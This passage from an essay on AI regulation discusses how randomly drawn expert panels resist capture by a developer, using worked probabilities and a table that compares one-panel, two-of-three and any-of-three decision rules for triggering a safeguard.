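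Random selection makes it harder to fill a panel with friendly members. Suppose a developer influences six people in a pool of 60, and the organiser draws a panel of eleven from that pool after settling the questions. The chance that all six are drawn, which would give the developer a majority, is about 1 in 108,000. But two were enough to defeat the trigger in the opening example, and the chance of drawing at least two is 30%. Random selection also cannot correct a biased pool. If most of the qualified people depend on the industry for work, most panels will have a majority of members who do.

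The regulator could use three panels drawn from separate pools. Suppose each pool has 60 people, six of them under the developer's influence, and two of those six on a panel are enough to keep its median below the trigger. A rival with the same number of allies might instead want to push the median above the trigger to delay a competitor's product.

| Rule | Chance the developer blocks a justified safeguard | Chance a rival forces an unjustified one |
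|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 30% | 30% |
| Two of three panels must reach the trigger | 22% | 22% |
| Any one of three panels is enough | 3% | 66% |

Requiring two panels to agree helps only a little in this example. Letting any one panel trigger the safeguard nearly eliminates the developer's chance of blocking it, but makes a false alarm much more likely. A regulator could accept that risk for a minor precaution but require two panels to agree before delaying a release.

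These figures assume the panels are independent. Three panels that read the same briefing from the developer could all make the same mistake, even if every member is honest. Each panel should therefore have its own organiser, funder and background file, but all three need the same resolution criteria so that the regulator can compare their answers.
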